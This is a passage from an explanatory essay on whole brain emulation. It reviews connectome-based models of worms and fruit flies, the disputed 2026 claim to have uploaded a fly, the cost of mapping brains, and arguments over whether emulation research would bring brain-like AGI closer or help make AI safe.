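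Researchers then need recordings from living brains to set the model's remaining values and test its predictions. No team has recorded every spike (the brief electrical pulse that most neurons use to signal) from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, but they are usually too slow to pick out single spikes.

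Finally, the model needs a computer, and some kind of body and surroundings to interact with. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a whole mouse brain with simplified neurons would take about 10¹⁴ calculations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single top-end AI chip is fast enough but has less than a third of the memory needed. So computing power is a smaller obstacle than data, at least for a mouse.

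### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years' work. They combined sections from five animals and found about 5,000 chemical synapses. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to build a complete virtual worm from this map and other data.

The virtual worm can crawl, but it can't yet learn or find its way by smell and temperature as a real worm does. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the simulated nervous system moves the body but receives no sensory feedback from it. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm, which includes 136 of the worm's neurons, added that feedback and can zigzag towards an attractive chemical.

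Progress has been slow partly because the worm's neurons also communicate outside their synapses. Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act for seconds to hours. The simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed include none of them.

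A worm also switches between roaming and staying near food, and becomes inactive for a long time after a large meal. These states are the nearest thing it has to motives. If they depend on slow chemical signals, a model built only from the wiring won't reproduce them.

Another group trained artificial networks to predict the worm's neural activity from recordings of 284 animals, without using its wiring diagram. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. The group's results suggest that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Even then, the network would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because its internal workings need not match the worm's.

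### The fly

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, containing 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a working model of 127,400 neurons built from an earlier version of the map.

Each model neuron behaves like a leaky bucket. Signals from other neurons fill it, some of the charge drains away, and the neuron fires and empties if the level reaches a threshold. The more synapses one neuron has onto another, the larger its effect on that neuron. The researchers used predictions of each neuron's chemical messenger to decide whether the neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours. They set the strength of a single synapse themselves and took the remaining values from earlier work.

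The researchers tested the model on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. The researchers used the model to predict whether activating each of 106 types of neuron would make MN9 fire, then activated the same types in living flies, using genes that make neurons respond to light.

| Model's prediction | Fly lifted its proboscis | Fly did not |
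|---|---|---|
| It will (11 types) | 10 | 1 |
| It won't (95 types) | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting "it won't" every time would have been right for 87%. The ten hits out of 11 are more impressive, since picking 11 types at random would find only one or two. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only one run out of 100 when the researchers shuffled them. The wiring therefore contains a lot of information about this behaviour.

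The model missed Phantom, a cell type that makes real flies extend the proboscis. The researchers suspect this is because all the model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so activating an inhibitory neuron by itself has no effect on the others. The model also gave no role to Usnea, a cell type that real flies need for feeding. Further experiments suggested that Usnea works through a neuropeptide.

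The model copies part of the route from taste to movement, but it also leaves out what makes a fly want food at one time and not another. A fly that has eaten enough may ignore sugar, but the model responds to sugar the same way every time.

### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and ate. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, then wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), claims much less. It describes joining Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body, and says the result doesn't prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, worked on the project.

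The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, a few of its output neurons send commands to the body, and the body's new position changes what the brain senses. Then the cycle repeats. Most of what viewers saw did not come from a copied brain:

| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections inside the brain | Mapped from a real fly |
| Behaviour of each neuron | The simple "leaky bucket" rule |
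| Vision | A separate model, partly trained on a visual task, with little effect on what the fly did |
| Links from brain to body | A handful of output neurons, with settings the team chose by hand |
| Walking | Existing controllers trained to imitate flies |
| Nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord | Left out |
| Hunger, hormones and learning | Largely missing |

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, points out that a short script could have produced much the same video just by telling the body to groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk forward. In a living fly, the nerve cord, which the essay puts at about 15,000 neurons, turns a command such as "go forward" into coordinated movements of six legs.

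The Carboncopies Foundation makes a similar criticism in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. The foundation wants brain emulation to succeed, so it has no obvious reason to belittle the work. It argues that the virtual body could make even random signals look like a fly's behaviour. It would judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living animal's, and would expect an upload to have the memories of one particular fly.

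Some of Eon's own advisers were unhappy too. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth said he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted his comment. Andregg told The Verge that there are different levels of uploading. But if a simplified model of the wiring counts as a partial upload, Shiu's team had already made one in 2024.

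None of this undermines the earlier feeding experiments, which tested the brain model against real flies. The video shows the model with a body, but that version had no comparable test.

A reader of the LessWrong essay asked whether a flawed human upload would lose its abilities or its values first. The fly model is slight evidence that values could go first, since it reproduced a feeding reflex but not the hunger that normally controls it. A reflex is much simpler than an accountant's skill, so the comparison may not extend to people. But the fly result fits Bostrom's worry, in the debate over emulation safety, that a crude copy could work well while lacking the original person's character.

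Another reader hoped that large brains would tolerate crude copying, because artificial networks keep working after engineers remove connections or round off their numbers. A third replied that a tiny dose of LSD profoundly changes a person's mind. The drug barely changes the wiring, so an emulation with an accurate connectome could still go wrong through a similar error in its chemistry.

### From a cubic millimetre to a person

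The largest dense map of a mammal's brain, published by the MICrONS project in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, or about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. People have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. In a similar volume of human cortex, they have fully proofread 104 of roughly 16,000 cells. A whole human brain is more than a million times larger than the mouse sample.

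Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. Adjusted for inflation, the 1986 worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse would cost $7 billion, and mapping the 86 billion in a person would cost $8.6 trillion. These figures are probably too low, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

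The cost fell from $16,500 to $100 over nearly 40 years, halving about every five years. Reducing the cost for a human brain to $10 billion would take nearly ten more halvings, or about 50 years at that rate. If better software halved the cost every year, it would take about ten years. AI has already cut some tracing errors by at least 90%, so the faster rate is possible, at least for a while.

A working emulation would still need more than a map. The teams could spend years slicing and photographing preserved tissue, but they can't record a living brain that way. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose learning the rules by which structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure nearly everything, and using those rules to fill the gaps in data from larger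 brains. A first test may come from a larval zebrafish. Researchers recorded about 70,000 of its neurons for two hours and expected to release the same fish's connectome within about a year.

According to the LessWrong essay, much of the fly research community thought before the Eon video that uploading even a fly was probably decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

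AI built from scratch has far more people and money behind it than brain emulation, and it is advancing much faster. The first map of half a fly's brain appeared in 2020, when language models struggled to stay coherent over a few pages. By 2026, fly researchers had complete maps and a model of some reflexes, while companies were selling language models that could write and test software. Nobody knows when either route will reach AGI, but emulation would have to speed up enormously to get there first. AI might speed it up by automating the laboratory work, but an AI that could do most of that work might already be close to AGI.

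### Whether emulation research leads to brain-like AGI

Bostrom worries that emulation research would bring brain-like AGI closer, because people trying to emulate brains might learn enough to build a brain-like AGI before they finish. This is an example of what he calls "technology coupling", where work on one technology also advances another.

The shortage of data makes this more likely. When a team can't measure part of a brain, it can train an artificial network to do that part's job. The vision model in Eon's fly used a real wiring pattern, but its makers trained it to detect motion. A commenter on the LessWrong essay described Chinese researchers who reportedly went further, turning the fly connectome into an artificial network and training it to control a virtual body. Each substitution makes the machine less like a copy of one animal and more like a new learning system with a brain's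 layout.

One motive for emulation research, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, is the hope of building AI whose architecture resembles ours, which might make it easier to align with human values. Bostrom's ranking suggests that such AI would be harder to align, unless the builders also copy the drives that make people care about each other.

People who worry about AI have argued over whether to support projects like OpenWorm. Opponents fear that better models of cells and circuits will lead to a powerful machine whose behaviour nobody can guarantee, and would prefer progress on AI with a cleaner mathematical design. Supporters expect emulation to improve gradually. They also argue that the sooner the modelling works, the weaker the available computers will be, so the first working emulation would be too slow and expensive to suddenly overtake everyone.

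Opponents reply that increasing a machine's power gradually doesn't make it controllable. A gun that sometimes fires in a random direction is still dangerous if its power increases gradually. Supporters also argue that a safe AI would need to recognise suffering, perhaps even in an unfamiliar circuit, and that nobody can define suffering precisely without studying brains. Brain research might therefore contribute to safety as well as capability.

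After more than a decade, OpenWorm has produced neither the faithful virtual worm its supporters hoped for nor the noticeable advance towards AGI its critics feared. A worm has no cortex, and the virtual one doesn't learn. A project that worked out how the human cortex learns would be much more useful to an AGI developer, so the argument against supporting brain emulation is stronger for mammals than for worms.

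Coupling also matters less if AI built from scratch will arrive first regardless. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom's case for promoting emulation is stronger when the two technologies are likely to arrive at about the same time. If emulation is 30 years behind, bringing it forward by five years is unlikely to change which comes first.

### Eth's case for probes

Eth recommends nanoscale probes, which he thinks would help emulation more than they would help brain-like AGI. These devices, which do not exist yet, would be small enough to work in large numbers inside a living brain and measure what happens within individual synapses.

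He doubts that the 2008 plan could succeed without them. A dead brain shows structure but no activity, and cells in a dish may not behave as they do in the body. Much of the brain's processing also happens inside cells, or through chemicals that drift between them. An emulation would have to reproduce these details accurately, but the builders of a brain-like AGI could ignore many of them or write a different algorithm that does the same job.

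He admits that probes would also help brain-like AGI compete with AI built from scratch, but he expects emulation and brain-like AGI to arrive close together. A small push could therefore change which of those two comes first, without helping either to overtake AI from scratch. Suppose AI from scratch would take 20 years, brain-like AGI 40 and emulation 43. If probes cut the second figure to 35 and the third to 33, emulation would move ahead of brain-like AGI. (These numbers are invented.)

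In this example, AI built from scratch still arrives first, so the probes change only which technology comes second. They would matter more if progress on AI from scratch stalled.

The claim that probes favour emulation also has a problem, because probes could help builders of brain-like AGI too. A device that could watch thousands of synapses change while an animal learns would be one of the best tools for discovering how the brain learns. Those builders might not need every detail, but the probes could give them the general principle they lack. Eth's argument works only if finding that principle is easy without probes, or if the probes reveal it so late that emulation is nearly ready.

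More broadly, he advises speeding up the safer technology instead of trying to slow the dangerous one. He thinks that if neuroscience gets far ahead of the probes, it is likely to favour brain-like AGI.

### Byrnes's case for wiring maps

Byrnes opposes publishing the cortex's learning algorithms but supports mapping whole mouse brains. His division of the brain gives some reason to expect more benefit than harm from this. If the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, a map could show where each one gets its signals and where it sends them. But a map of an adult cortex shows the connections left by learning, and doesn't directly show the rule that produced them. Someone might still work out the rule from the map, especially with recordings from the same animal.

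A wiring map is also a limited guide to the drives. The fly model did not capture the role of Usnea because it left out neuropeptides, and the hypothalamus relies heavily on such chemicals. A map with chemical labels would be a much better guide to human motives than an electron microscope image alone.

### What emulation could learn without revealing how brains learn

Some kinds of data would help emulation much more than they would help a builder of brain-like AGI. Nobody has measured the difference, but what each kind contains suggests a rough order, from the least useful for building a new learning machine to the most:

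| Research | What it gives an emulation | What it gives a builder of brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper slicing, imaging and storage | An affordable map | Nothing until somebody maps a brain |
| One person's exact connections | Much of her memory and character | Little more than a map of anyone else's brain would |
| Circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem | Her innate drives | Drives to copy, but probably not the main learning algorithm |
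| General layout of the cortex | The framework for everything she has learned | Hints about how to arrange a learning system |
| Changes in synapses during learning | The ability to form new memories | Possibly the learning rule itself |

The second row is the clearest case of data that mainly helps emulation. An AGI developer has no use for the particular synapses that store a woman's memories of her sister, but without them the emulation would not be her. Collecting that data, however, requires scanning her whole cortex, and the scan will also show the cortex's general layout.

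Emulation also can't avoid the last row for long. An emulation with fixed synapses might answer questions about its past, but like a person with severe amnesia, it couldn't remember what it had worked out that morning. It therefore couldn't spend years working to make AI safe, which is one of the main reasons people give for building emulations first.

The plan to infer function from structure creates a similar difficulty. If researchers find simple rules that predict how a neuron behaves from its shape and chemistry, anyone can use those rules to design a new brain. If they instead train a network to make the predictions, they may get a usable emulation without learning much about the principles, but would then find it harder to tell whether the emulation's motives were right.

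Researchers could still develop cheaper scanning and map the circuits behind drives before they study learning in the cortex in detail. That would shorten the period in which people know how to build a brain-like learner but not how to give it human concern for others. But neuroscientists would have to postpone some of the most interesting questions in their field, and many of them study learning for reasons unrelated to AI, such as treating dementia.
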